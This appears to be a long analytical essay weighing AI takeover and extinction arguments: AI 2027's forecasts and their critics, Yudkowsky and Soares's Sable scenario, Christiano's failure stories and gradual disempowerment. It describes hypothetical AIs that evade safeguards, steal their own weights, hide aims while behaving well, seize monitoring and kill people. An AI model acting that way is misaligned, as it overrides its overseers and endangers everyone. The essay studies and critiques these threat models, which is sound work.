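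That makes the capture of Washington easier to believe, but it does less to explain why other governments are ineffective. In October 2027 European leaders, India, Israel and Russia all demand a pause, and by 2029 they are watching the arms build-up "in horror". None of them does anything that works, and AI 2027 doesn't explain why.

### How the forecasters got their dates

AI 2027 bases the starting date of its takeoff on measurements by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR estimates an agent's "time horizon", the length of programming task it can complete, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. In 2024 the time horizon was doubling about every four months, down from every seven. If the doublings kept getting faster, by March 2027 agents would succeed at 80 per cent of tasks that take a person years. The forecasters combined this trend with estimates of how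 METR's tasks differ from real work to get a probability distribution for the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming job the company's best engineer can do, but faster and more cheaply.

A second model covers the takeoff. For each further milestone, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need to reach it without AI, then shortened that time to allow for AI doing the research. At ten times the normal speed, for instance, five months would produce as much algorithmic progress as 50 ordinary months. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August and superintelligence in December. The authors thought that events could plausibly move up to five times faster or slower, so the developments they place in 2027 might take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

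Many readers took the title *AI 2027* as a prediction that everything in the scenario would happen in 2027. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but a footnote gives their medians, the dates by which they thought the odds were even, as 2028 to 2035.

A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal took the timelines model apart two months after publication. In titotal (2025), *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the main target is the assumption that the time horizon grows superexponentially, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. A simple example shows why this is such a strong assumption. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time. Infinitely many doublings then take

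4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

On this curve, the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months wherever it started, so the abilities of present systems hardly matter. An agent that starts with a horizon of 1 minute instead of 15 reaches tasks of one working year (2,000 hours) only three or four months later. If the horizon doubled every four months throughout, the delay would be almost 16 months.

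The assumption of superexponential growth has some logic, since a person who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one. But this supports only the general shape of the growth, not the rate at which the doublings should shorten, and the forecast depends heavily on that rate. One modeller writes in *The practical value of flawed models* that they had already set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the simulation, because it looked suspicious. They still thought titotal had found problems that an outsider would miss.

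titotal wanted a model to have a strong conceptual justification, or a good fit with existing data, before people made decisions based on it. Lifland replied that the model was imperfect but the "least bad" one available, and that publishing it let others see where the dates came from. A reviewer in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* was grateful for the substance of the critique but thought that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. That seems fair, although "least bad" is a weak recommendation when all of the available models might be poor.

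The forecasters have since moved a good way towards their critic on the central point. In July 2025 they announced changes that pushed the median back by a year and a half, and in December they corrected a wrongly generated curve in one of their graphs. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what time horizon would amount to fully automated coding, and people disagree so strongly about superexponential growth that the method can give vastly different dates. They added forecasts based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

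titotal's criticism concerns only the dates. If he is right, the forecast gives little reason to expect a superhuman coder in 2027, but one that arrived in 2037 could set off the same events.

### The record for 2025 and 2026

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared their scenario with what had happened by the end of its first year. They found that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which they revised to roughly 75 per cent in July 2026 using newer data. They were grading their own predictions, which warrants some suspicion, but they chose the less flattering average. They grouped the predictions by category, whereas counting each one separately would have given 75 per cent originally.

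AI 2027's predictions erred in both directions. It predicted that the best model would score 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs, but the best score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. AI also sped up research less than expected. Its authors thought most of their descriptions had held up, including that personal assistants could book things but attracted few users.

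Whether time horizons grew as fast as predicted depends on which prediction is used. They grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty graph that readers had actually seen.

At 65 per cent of the story's pace, the 32 months from April 2025 to December 2027 would become 49, which puts superintelligence in mid-2029. The authors also expected growth in computing power to slow, so their model gave mid-2030. At that time Kokotajlo's own median for full coding automation was 2029, and Lifland's was the early 2030s.

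The forecasts then moved earlier again in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that coding agents had improved faster than expected, and that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The change came partly from new measurements and partly from Kokotajlo's judgement. He had assumed that automated coding would require a time horizon of three years, but cut this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much.

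No one has fully graded the 2026 predictions yet, but some can be compared with what happened. In the scenario, Agent-1 in early 2026 is like a "scatterbrained employee" who needs a day's work cut into small pieces. By December 2026, real agents often finished a day's work unaided. OpenBrain, the company in the scenario, first keeps its best model for internal use in January 2027, but real companies were already holding back stronger models by the end of 2026.

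The most important comparison is research speed. In autumn 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not be surprising. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted this as a 1.7-times speed-up from AI alone, which they judged to be five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

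The 1.7 figure covers all AI progress, while the speed-ups in the first table cover only algorithms, so they aren't directly comparable. If algorithms make up half of progress, an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires algorithms to improve 2.4 times as fast. The scenario reaches that rate around January 2027. By this rough conversion, reality is about two months ahead of the scenario instead of five, which is still remarkable given that many people dismissed it as far too fast.

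It is unclear how far the new forecast can be trusted. It relies more on METR's report than on any other evidence. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model gave such an acceleration less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November, and the group has not settled what was wrong with that model. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions from many sceptics and, at the other extreme, from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Direct tests of automated AI research provide some evidence about who is right.

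Even if all of AI 2027's predictions so far had been correct, they would mainly support the first of the five steps. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 is not evidence of how a committee would vote in October 2027 or what a superintelligence would do with its drones.

### Kaveh and the physical world

"AI 2027" describes the killing in 55 words, which supports Kaveh's complaint that extinction scenarios rush their endings. Kaveh asks whether, how and why a misaligned superintelligence would kill nearly everyone. Kaveh thinks scenario writers have extended the idea of hacking a computer to the physical world, as though a superintelligence could duplicate the world's supply chains overnight or secretly prepare a simultaneous global attack.

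This is partly unfair to *AI 2027*. Its machines spend about two years on their build-out and do it openly, while investors provide trillions of dollars and human workers build the factories. *AI 2027* also gives reasons for the speed. A car factory today produces about its own weight in vehicles in less than a year, so a fully robotic economy might double in about that time. It acknowledges that this is guesswork, and compares it to asking the inventors of the steam engine how long a modern car factory would take to produce its own weight in cars.

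But the numbers in AI 2027 strengthen Kaveh's point about materials. AI 2027 says that economic growth in its story speeds up about 32 times (1.5 orders of magnitude), which would shorten the economy's present doubling time of 20 years to seven or eight months. Factories that made a million robots a month at the end of 2028 and grew at that rate would make about another 46 million by mid-2030. The world's car makers build about twice that many vehicles a year. It is hard to see how 46 million robots would crowd the economic zones and large parts of the ocean and then need the prairies and icecaps too. That ending requires much faster growth. AI 2027 does discuss robots that double their numbers in weeks, like insects, or in hours, like algae, but only as something that might eventually be possible.

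A slower build-out would only delay the ending, perhaps by decades, but detection could prevent it. In the story, governments approve of the factories, so these can be built openly, but the weapons have to be hidden. AI 2027 relies on an earlier step, in which AI has already taken over the monitoring and won the trust of the officials who might object. The attack could fail if anyone kept an independent watch, a possibility AI 2027 doesn't discuss. It deals with people in bunkers and submarines in half a sentence, although their survival would make the attack a catastrophe rather than an extinction.

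Kaveh's question about motive is also hard to answer from the text. By 2029 everyone in the story knows that humans would lose a fight, so people are no longer a threat. They are only in the way, and an AI that can get permission for almost anything could ask them to move. AI 2027 compares the AI's concern for human preferences to our concern for those of insects. Such indifference could be deadly, but humans have never set out to kill every insect.

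### Pinker and Alexander

The same ending set off a public quarrel in the autumn of 2026. Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a debate with money at stake because some of Pinker's social media posts had annoyed him. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth. He accepted that AI has real dangers but thought that "doomerism may be counterproductive". In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed about debates but said he had wanted one because he considered Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable.

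*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), published in November, answered at length. Pinker begins by quoting the passage from *AI 2027* in which the AI kills people, under the heading "Really? Really?", and dwells on how odd it would be for an AI to cure most diseases, end poverty and then exterminate the people it has helped. He also notes that 2027, the authors' most likely year, was about six weeks away.

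The remark about the year concerns only the dates, and the authors' median estimates were always later. Alexander's earlier posts explain the oddity. *Introducing AI 2027* (Alexander, 2025) puts the earliest date for a move against humans at 2030, because only then would AI have automated enough of the economy to survive without people. Until then, a hostile AI would have strong reason to keep people healthy and content. A separate study by the think tank RAND examines what an AI would need to manage without them.

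The timing rests on an argument about bottlenecks that Alexander (2025) made in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Sceptics expect a shortage of computing power to slow AI progress, and factory building and regulation to slow AI's effect on the economy. If both bottlenecks hold, AI and the economy improve each other gradually over a long period. In the scenario, better algorithms loosen the first bottleneck, taking AI to superintelligence while computing power grows at its normal rate. A superintelligence then tackles the second. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the second would hold much longer, which is their main disagreement with *AI 2027*.

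Pinker also attacks Alexander's estimate that AI has between a one-in-five and a one-in-three chance of wiping out humanity. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker's description of such figures as "moods with decimal points". The precise dates in *AI 2027* don't support Alexander's estimate, because the models behind them forecast when AI will acquire certain abilities and don't calculate a probability of extinction. His estimate is a personal judgement about the whole chain of events, though that doesn't make it worthless. Robbins also observes that both men think AI is dangerous and needs regulation, and that neither wants to ban it.

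Pinker's more serious challenge concerns the scenario's route to extinction. Introducing an interview with Pinker in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, Shermer (2026) asks whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power. *AI 2027* explains how training could produce that desire. If it simply assumed the desire, its second step would fail. Knowledge, resources and influence help with almost any task, so a system rewarded for finishing tasks may learn to seek them, at first as a means and later for their own sake. Organisations often develop in this way without anyone intending it. *AI 2027* itself calls it "best-guess speculation" that an AI would do the same, and would want these things strongly enough to kill for them.

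## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, and the claim that only the ending is predictable

*AI 2027* tries to trace a step-by-step path from present-day systems to extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the argument for expecting extinction does not need one. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they separate "hard calls", such as the exact weather a month from now, from "easy calls". They explain in the book's *Why did you pick this setup?* that an aspect of the future is an easy call when almost all pathways lead to the same endpoint. Their easy call is that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods.

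The arithmetic behind this is sound. Suppose someone does build a superintelligence, and events can then follow any of several routes r₁, r₂ and so on. Then

P(extinction) = P(r₁) × P(extinction | r₁) + P(r₂) × P(extinction | r₂) + …

If extinction is nearly certain on every route, it is nearly certain overall, whichever route is most likely. We can predict that a marble dropped into a bowl will end up at the bottom, even though we can't predict its path, because gravity and friction act on it wherever it rolls. Yudkowsky and Soares need an equally general reason to expect extinction on routes that nobody has described, and they try to give one in Part I of the book.

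### The argument of Part I

The argument starts from how companies make AI. Engineers arrange billions of numbers and let a fairly simple procedure adjust them over months until the system predicts text well and completes tasks. They understand the procedure but not what the numbers encode. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for Lawfare, Kraus (2025) repeats the book's comparison with parents, who know how to make a baby but can't tell from its DNA how it will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted". When a version of ChatGPT flattered its users too much, Soares says in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), OpenAI had no line of code to correct. It could only add an instruction telling the model to stop, which he says largely failed.

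They then argue that training does not fix a system's aims. Evolution favoured humans who reproduced, and gave them a taste for sugar and fat because this kept them alive. Once people could make their own food, the same taste led them to Doritos. Soares adds that two observers of early humans could disagree about whether humans cared about reproduction itself or only about things that happened to lead to it. Both would expect cleverer humans to have more children, and only the invention of contraception would show who was right. Similarly, a chatbot would seem helpful whether it had the aims its makers intended or merely aims that overlap with them in training. Soares therefore gives more weight to the odd cases in which chatbots invent case law or encourage a user's delusions despite their makers' attempts to stop them.

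The last part of the argument concerns what a far more capable system would do with such aims. It could harm people without hating them, because more sunlight and more computers would help it with almost any goal. Soares compares the people in its way to ants on the site of a new skyscraper. He doesn't think a little concern for humans would save us either, since people were fond of wolves and still bred them into dogs.

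The middle of this argument is the easiest to dispute. Kraus points out that no engineer paused evolution to test the results and make changes. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in the American magazine *The Argument*, notes that a chatbot asked for 2 + 2 answers four every time, so training does make some behaviour reliable. The reviewer was unsure both before and after reading the book whether anyone could shape an AI's aims well enough. The odd cases show that training misses its target, but not how badly it would miss in a system much cleverer than any that exists, and the analogy with evolution is a weak basis for near certainty.

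The same reviewer says the book hardly defends its premise that nobody can build a superintelligence without giving it long-term aims of its own. The reviewer suggests that most people who are relaxed about AI are picturing a much better ChatGPT that cures cancer when asked. Such a system may be possible, but companies are working hard on agents that pursue goals over long periods, so they could choose to give a superintelligence long-term aims even if they don't have to.

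### Sable

Part II of the book, "One Extinction Scenario", tells the story of Sable, an AI that a company called Galvanic has just finished training. Sable reasons in strings of numbers that researchers can't yet read. It evades its safeguards, steals a copy of its own weights and runs the copy where nobody is watching. It gains access to biological laboratories and releases a virus that seems mild but causes many kinds of cancer, so that people turn to AI for the cures. Later it improves itself into a superintelligence, invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels, and sends probes into space.

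Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II* that the Sable story "isn't a prediction". They wrote it to tie the abstract arguments together and make the danger feel real. They set it in the near future because that was easier to write, and they gave Sable several options at each turn to suggest that blocking one would not have helped. They also slowed the story down because they thought readers would find a faster version less plausible, though it could happen in reality. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* they write that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have jumped from the opening of its first chapter to the contents of its last.

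This is an unusual admission for a scenario. It means that the reply to a critic who objects to a leap in the story is that the leap could have been bigger. The book's online supplement treats the ending differently, calling it an "actual best guess" about what is physically possible. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* therefore defends the part of its story furthest from present technology and treats the part closest to it as optional.

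The story assumes one of the five steps, capability growth, because Sable already has its abilities when the story opens. The case for expecting harmful aims is in Part I of the book. The story illustrates how Sable could gain access and how people could fail to stop it, but it isn't a prediction that events would go that way. It explains the killing better than *AI 2027* does, because machines that take over the planet's whole surface would also reach people in bunkers. But that mechanism needs self-replicating factories that no one knows how to build.

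Yudkowsky and Soares say that ten or a hundred such stories would be more convincing than one. That would be true if the stories were independent, but a hundred stories by the same two people would share the same assumptions about how easily a superintelligence can invent things. If those assumptions are wrong, all hundred stories fail. Yudkowsky and Soares also invite unpersuaded readers to write a detailed story in which everything goes well, and report that such stories tend to make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. This is a fair challenge to optimists, but it doesn't support the claim that nearly all routes end badly, since someone who can't write a convincing story with a good ending may be just as unable to write one with a bad ending.

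### What chess has that the world lacks

The Stockfish comparison carries much of the argument's weight, and people really can be sure who will win without knowing the moves. titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, estimated the chance of beating Stockfish in an even game at 1 in 1.3 million. The rating system used in chess gives the weaker player an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

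where D is the difference between the two ratings. Odds of 1 in 1.3 million correspond to a difference of about 2,450 points. With a difference of 400 the weaker player scores 1 in 11, and with 100 points it is 36 per cent. So the certainty in the Stockfish example comes from the size of the gap. It also comes from a long record of games, which is how anyone knows the ratings.

Starting with equal forces matters too. In 2008 the grandmaster Vadim Milov played a match against Rybka, then about the best chess program in the world. Rybka outscored Milov in the games with equal forces, but it started the others without a pawn or slightly more material, and Milov won the match by 4½ to 3½.

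Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who expects rapid progress and takes superintelligence seriously, builds on this in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. Governments and large companies already hold most of the world's resources, so a rogue AI would start at an enormous material disadvantage. In chess, both players see the whole board, and the rules are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead, but generals never have that much information. Kaveh's complaint about logistics also applies, since chess pieces don't need fuel to move.

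A comment on titotal's experiment, *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, argues that uncertainty limits the advantage of intelligence. Someone much cleverer than a meteorologist may still do no better at predicting the weather on a particular day a year from now. In a world this noisy, greater intelligence improves results on average over a long time, and a struggle for control of the world might end before that advantage made much difference.

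That is right about a single contest, but an AI might not have to stake everything on one. If it had a 55 per cent chance of winning each small contest, it would win the majority of 101 contests about 84 per cent of the time, and the majority of 1,001 almost always. This depends on whether it can lose a contest without anyone noticing and switching it off.

The real world also favours a stronger player more than chess does. Chess players take turns, so a program that thinks a thousand times faster than its opponent still has to wait for the reply. Stockfish can't copy itself, recruit the opponent's pieces or invent new ones. Both chess players also know they are in a game, whereas an AI with hidden aims could look like a useful product for years. One reader of the chess experiment asked why a machine that would lose an open fight wouldn't wait until it could win.

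Other comparisons in the debate are weaker than chess because they confuse intelligence with what intelligence has already produced. Yudkowsky and Soares liken humanity to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. The modern army would win because it has tanks and two centuries of industry behind it, though its soldiers are no cleverer than the cavalrymen. The example assumes that the AI already has the technology, when critics doubt that it could get it. *The Argument*'s reviewer prefers to compare us to five-year-olds plotting to shut a parent in a bedroom so that they can eat ice cream. The children would fail because they don't know what it takes to trap an adult. This example is better because the difference is mostly in knowledge and planning, although the parent also owns the house and is strong enough to open the door.

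### Power over the physical world

Lee thinks the step from superhuman intelligence to power over the physical world is the weakest in the book, and he argues that it conflicts with the first chapters. There, Yudkowsky and Soares stress that some systems are too complex for anyone to predict. They say nobody could have foreseen the peacock's tail from the principles of natural selection, "no matter how clever you are". Yet they also offer a "best wild guess" that a superintelligence would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. Lee asks why a superintelligence should be able to predict living things if we can't. He expects that even a superintelligence would have to run experiments, which are slow and often go wrong.

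According to Kraus, the authors answer that a superintelligence would simulate what it could, extract more from existing data, and design its inventions with wide margins for whatever it still didn't know. It would also use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. These are sensible ways to need fewer experiments, but "less than a week" is still a guess, as the authors themselves say. Kraus thinks microscopic factories might still be very hard for an AI that was only moderately superhuman.

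Lee's historical example is the Manhattan Project. Its physicists made a decisive weapon possible, but Roosevelt and Truman kept control of it, because enriching uranium took the resources of a state. The clearest case is Szilard, who first thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In July 1945 he organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender. Seventy scientists signed the petition, but Truman probably never saw it. The example shows that a discovery doesn't by itself give the discoverer power. It is less reassuring about AI, because Szilard did not want to rule and could not copy himself.

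Lee also notes that a person can easily avoid losing to a chess program by running a second copy and playing the moves it recommends. He expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly cleverer than the cleverest people, and rival companies to catch up within months. The contest would then be between the best AI and humans advised by the second-best. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to steer the second AI either, and that the AIs might cooperate with one another and exclude humans. This reply succeeds if they are right about alignment. Otherwise, humans could use other AIs to defend themselves, so Lee's objection about power depends more on alignment than he suggests.

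### Routes that nobody can write down

Some of the detail may be missing for the reasons Nielsen gave: a recipe for extinction would be dangerous to publish, and a system cleverer than us would see possibilities that we don't. But in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he acknowledges the critics' best example, Szilard and Einstein's warning to Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. They gave him specifics rather than an intuition, explaining which materials could split, how the process would run away, how this related to German trade policy, and what the American government should do. Nielsen thinks it is reasonable to want the same for AI, but that it is harder to provide.

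A third difficulty on his list is that a strong enough argument would make its own prediction false, because people who believed it would act to prevent the disaster. This difficulty differs from the others because a warning that leads to a ban has achieved its purpose, even though the prediction was wrong.

The difficulty about cleverer systems can be partly solved. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, proposes starting with machines we can imagine, such as a billion AIs that each match the top human experts. If researchers can show that these could develop molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion cleverer ones surely could too, even though nobody can say how. If they find that the expert-level AIs probably couldn't, they can ask exactly which further abilities would be needed. Epoch AI observes that people have thought hard about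 how good AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult the inventions in these stories are.

Its model for such work is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who in 1903 showed that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. He derived an equation for the speed that a rocket gains:

Δv = u × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here u is the exhaust speed, m₀ the rocket's mass with fuel and m₁ its mass without. Reaching orbit takes a Δv of roughly 9.4 kilometres per second. With gunpowder, whose exhaust speed is perhaps 1 kilometre per second, a single-stage rocket would have to weigh about 12,000 times as much at launch as when its fuel runs out. With hydrogen and oxygen, whose exhaust speed is about 4.5 kilometres per second, the ratio is eight. Anyone could check Tsiolkovsky's reasoning and see which fuels would fail, even though he could not have built the rocket.

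Epoch AI admits that it picked successes. Even so, the example suggests that a critic can ask for a possible route without asking for a prediction of the actual one. Yudkowsky and Soares could show that, by one route, a given number of machines could build Sable's factories in a given time, without claiming that history will follow that route. Such work could study solar power or mining robots rather than weapons, so Nielsen's worry about dangerous detail would rule out only some of it.

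### The missing years

MIRI's essay *The Problem* makes a shorter version of the book's argument, and its sharpest criticism came from people who share most of the worry. The essay states that AI vastly outperforms any human as soon as it can do something at all, or very soon afterwards. Readers disputed this in the comments, and one of the essay's defenders conceded that it was hyperbole. By that defender's rough count, Go programs took about eight years to get from playing passably to far surpassing everyone, and chess programs took about forty. Chess therefore supports the claim that the stronger side wins, but not the claim that AI surpasses humans almost immediately.

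A critic who puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 35 per cent thought the exaggeration hid whole steps of the argument. If machines roughly as good as people at programming, research and computer security existed for several years before vastly superhuman ones, everyone would see that AI was a very big deal. Researchers could study misalignment in systems they could still contain, and could use those systems to work on alignment or guard their successors. The critic estimated that a three-year window would make a takeover about a third as likely. The critic argued that even someone who expects the window to be wasted ought to mention it, and that leaving it out makes the argument "kind of invalid".

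Yudkowsky and Soares deny that they rely on a fast takeoff. Soares calls recursive self-improvement "not central at all" to his case. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* says that sudden jumps are likely but that speed "doesn't affect the outcome", because AIs only have to keep improving until they surpass us. It explains the jumps by analogy with a nuclear reactor. If each neutron leads to 0.99 new ones on average, a thousand neutrons die out within a thousand generations. If each leads to 1.01, the thousand become about 21 million over the same period, even though the individual neutrons are no different.

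The reactor analogy illustrates well how smooth progress can have abrupt effects, but it gives no reason to expect a jump in AI soon. Fermi's team in Chicago measured the neutrons as they stacked each layer of their reactor, and predicted the layer at which the reaction would sustain itself. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that nobody can make such a prediction for AI, or knows how far present systems are from any such threshold.

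Their more important reply is that slow progress would not give humanity a second try. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a rebuttal to a review by Clara Collier, compares the situation to an asteroid that we have one chance to deflect. Experience with earlier spacecraft would help, but a miss would still kill everyone. A defender of *The Problem* made the same point using the example of a city that raises a dragon. The keepers can learn from the baby, but they find out whether their methods work on an adult only when it is strong enough to burn the city down. This is true whether it grows up in a day or a decade. If two dozen things change as it grows, and the keepers notice twelve early and imagine another six, they would still miss the remaining six.

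The critic agreed that moving from a safe test to a dangerous reality always carries some risk. But a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change alone doesn't show that the methods will probably fail. Someone has to explain why the change would break them. The most likely reason, on which the critic and MIRI partly agree, is that a hostile AI may behave well only while it is too weak to win. If the weaker systems aren't already scheming against their makers, the case for expecting failure is much less clear.

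Kraus complains that the world in the Sable story hasn't adapted to more capable AI. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing, no meaningful AI regulation exists, and nobody suspects an AI when the plague begins. The leading AI companies already test new models for deception before release, so Kraus was right that the story underestimates how much people would do. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that these efforts won't be enough. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* they argue that any channel that lets a superintelligence do good also lets it do harm, and that an AI shut out of DNA laboratories would found a cult, buy robots for a secret laboratory or do something that we can't anticipate.

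That last option works as a reply to any proposed safeguard, so it persuades few people who weren't already convinced. Its strength also depends on the gap between the AI and its opponents. If the machine is 2,450 rating points ahead, "it would find another way" is a reasonable reply. If it is 100 points ahead and its opponents have help from similar machines, anyone making the argument has to explain why each safeguard would fail. The size of the gap when the conflict comes depends on how quickly AI improves and on what people do in the meantime.

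The book answers the steam train objection only for readers who already grant a machine far beyond human ability with aims of its own. For everyone else, the objection still applies to how AI would become that capable, where Yudkowsky and Soares offer analogies and the observation that physics permits it. They also sketch an opening with no leap in capability, which most needs a step-by-step account but gets only four sentences. In it, AI spreads gradually through the economy, people patch its faults as they appear, and things go mostly fine until, one ordinary day, the machines could push humanity aside if they acted together.

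## Gradual disempowerment, or losing control through ordinary use

Paul Christiano gave a longer account of that quiet opening in *What failure looks like* (2019), six years before the book. In his story, people keep using AI because it works, and eventually they can no longer steer their own society. This differs from the usual picture of a malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise. Scenarios like Christiano's start from things that firms and governments already do, and they don't require anyone to build a superintelligence overnight, so if any extinction scenario can meet the steam train objection, it should be one of these.

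### Christiano's whimper and bang

Trial and error works well on goals that someone can measure quickly. A political campaign can test a hundred messages and keep the ones that win votes, but it has no such test for whether voters understood the choice. Institutions have this problem even without AI. In 2014 inspectors found that police in England and Wales failed to record about one in five reported crimes, and a parliamentary committee had already blamed numerical targets for distorting the figures. Christiano expects AI to make this much worse, because it can try far more ways of hitting a target. Companies would increasingly profit by manipulating customers, and police forces would reduce complaints by suppressing them.

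In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", people at first notice such problems and correct the targets. Then the system becomes too complicated for people to reason about and correct, and countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Many people sense that something has gone wrong, but there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that it has.

In Christiano's other ending, people lose control suddenly. Some AI systems might come to seek influence for its own sake, as the ones in *AI 2027* do, though Christiano said he didn't know how often training would produce them. They would behave well as long as society could recover from their failure. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack would set off failures in many automated systems at once, and the influence-seeking systems would gain more from the aftermath than from continuing to cooperate.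 People might get little warning, because the better they are at fixing small failures, the fewer medium-sized ones they will see.

So the whimper, unlike the bang, does not rely on hostile systems. It is also vaguer about the ending. Vox journalist Dylan Matthews took it to end in human irrelevance. A reader of Christiano's essay objected that such wording hides the violence, since by then any effective army would consist of machines, which could seize people's property or kill them. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people would be unable to reverse the changes because almost all the actors in the world, by then mostly AI systems, would not want them to.

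### Why institutions serve people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) described in much more detail how people could slowly lose control without any coordinated grab for power by AI. They think economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these institutions can't run without human labour and judgement. This dependence is easy to overlook because no economy or state has ever run without them.

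Wages have made up around 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply coffee in return for wages, and customers buy it with their own wages. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. AI might take over the new tasks as well. Firms that insist on human checks would then lose business to firms that don't, and people would stop training for jobs they expected to disappear. The resulting shortage of trained workers would increase the need to replace them.

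States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to staff the security services with humans, who can refuse an order. AI could do much of this work, and could also draft laws too complicated for citizens to understand.

The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that destroyed the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. This limit is weaker if AI systems also create ideas and pass them on. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users and newspapers wrote about it, their texts ended up in training data, and later models from other companies could adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI models could easily reproduce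 it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy institution cannot be relied on to correct a failing one, because institutions can influence each other for the worse just as effectively. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to sway the law and public opinion. Corrections can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it solves the economic problem, but people who used to fund the state now depend on it for their income. If it protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read.

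How worrying this is depends on how far societies treat people well because they are useful. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners and on people too disabled to work, who pay little tax and can't go on strike, and this counts against a simple version of the argument. But pensioners vote and have children whose work the economy depends on, and no state has yet had to decide how to treat a population in which nobody is useful.

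### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

Kulveit and colleagues' claim about tax revenue is the easiest part of their argument to follow step by step. The US federal government raises about half its revenue from individual income taxes, about a third from payroll taxes and about a tenth from taxes on company profits. Suppose AI takes over most paid work in a country with a similar tax system.

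| Link | What would confirm it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces paid work | Labour's share of national income falls far below 60 per cent and stays there | Displaced workers find new work at similar pay |
| Revenue shifts to AI companies | Taxes on AI profits overtake taxes on wages | Taxes on people's work still fund the state |
| The state neglects its citizens | Countries that rely more on AI revenue cut schools or restrict voting sooner than similar countries | Their elections and public services hold up |
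| Citizens can't reverse this | A government uses machines to enforce an order that police or soldiers have refused | Voters or strikers force a government to back down |
| People lose necessities | Public payments buy less food and housing while the economy grows | Payments keep up with the price of necessities |

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring labour's share of the economy and, separately, AI's share. Labour's share could mislead for years. In a simplified model they present, wages rise early in automation and collapse shortly before it is complete. Good wages in the meantime would therefore be weak evidence about whether the first link will hold.

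Their evidence for the third link comes from "rentier states", which live off oil or similar income and depend less on their citizens. The evidence is mixed. In 2001, Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over two centuries and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals had not made them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and still is. But it never stopped needing its workers, so its case tests only a mild version of the claim.

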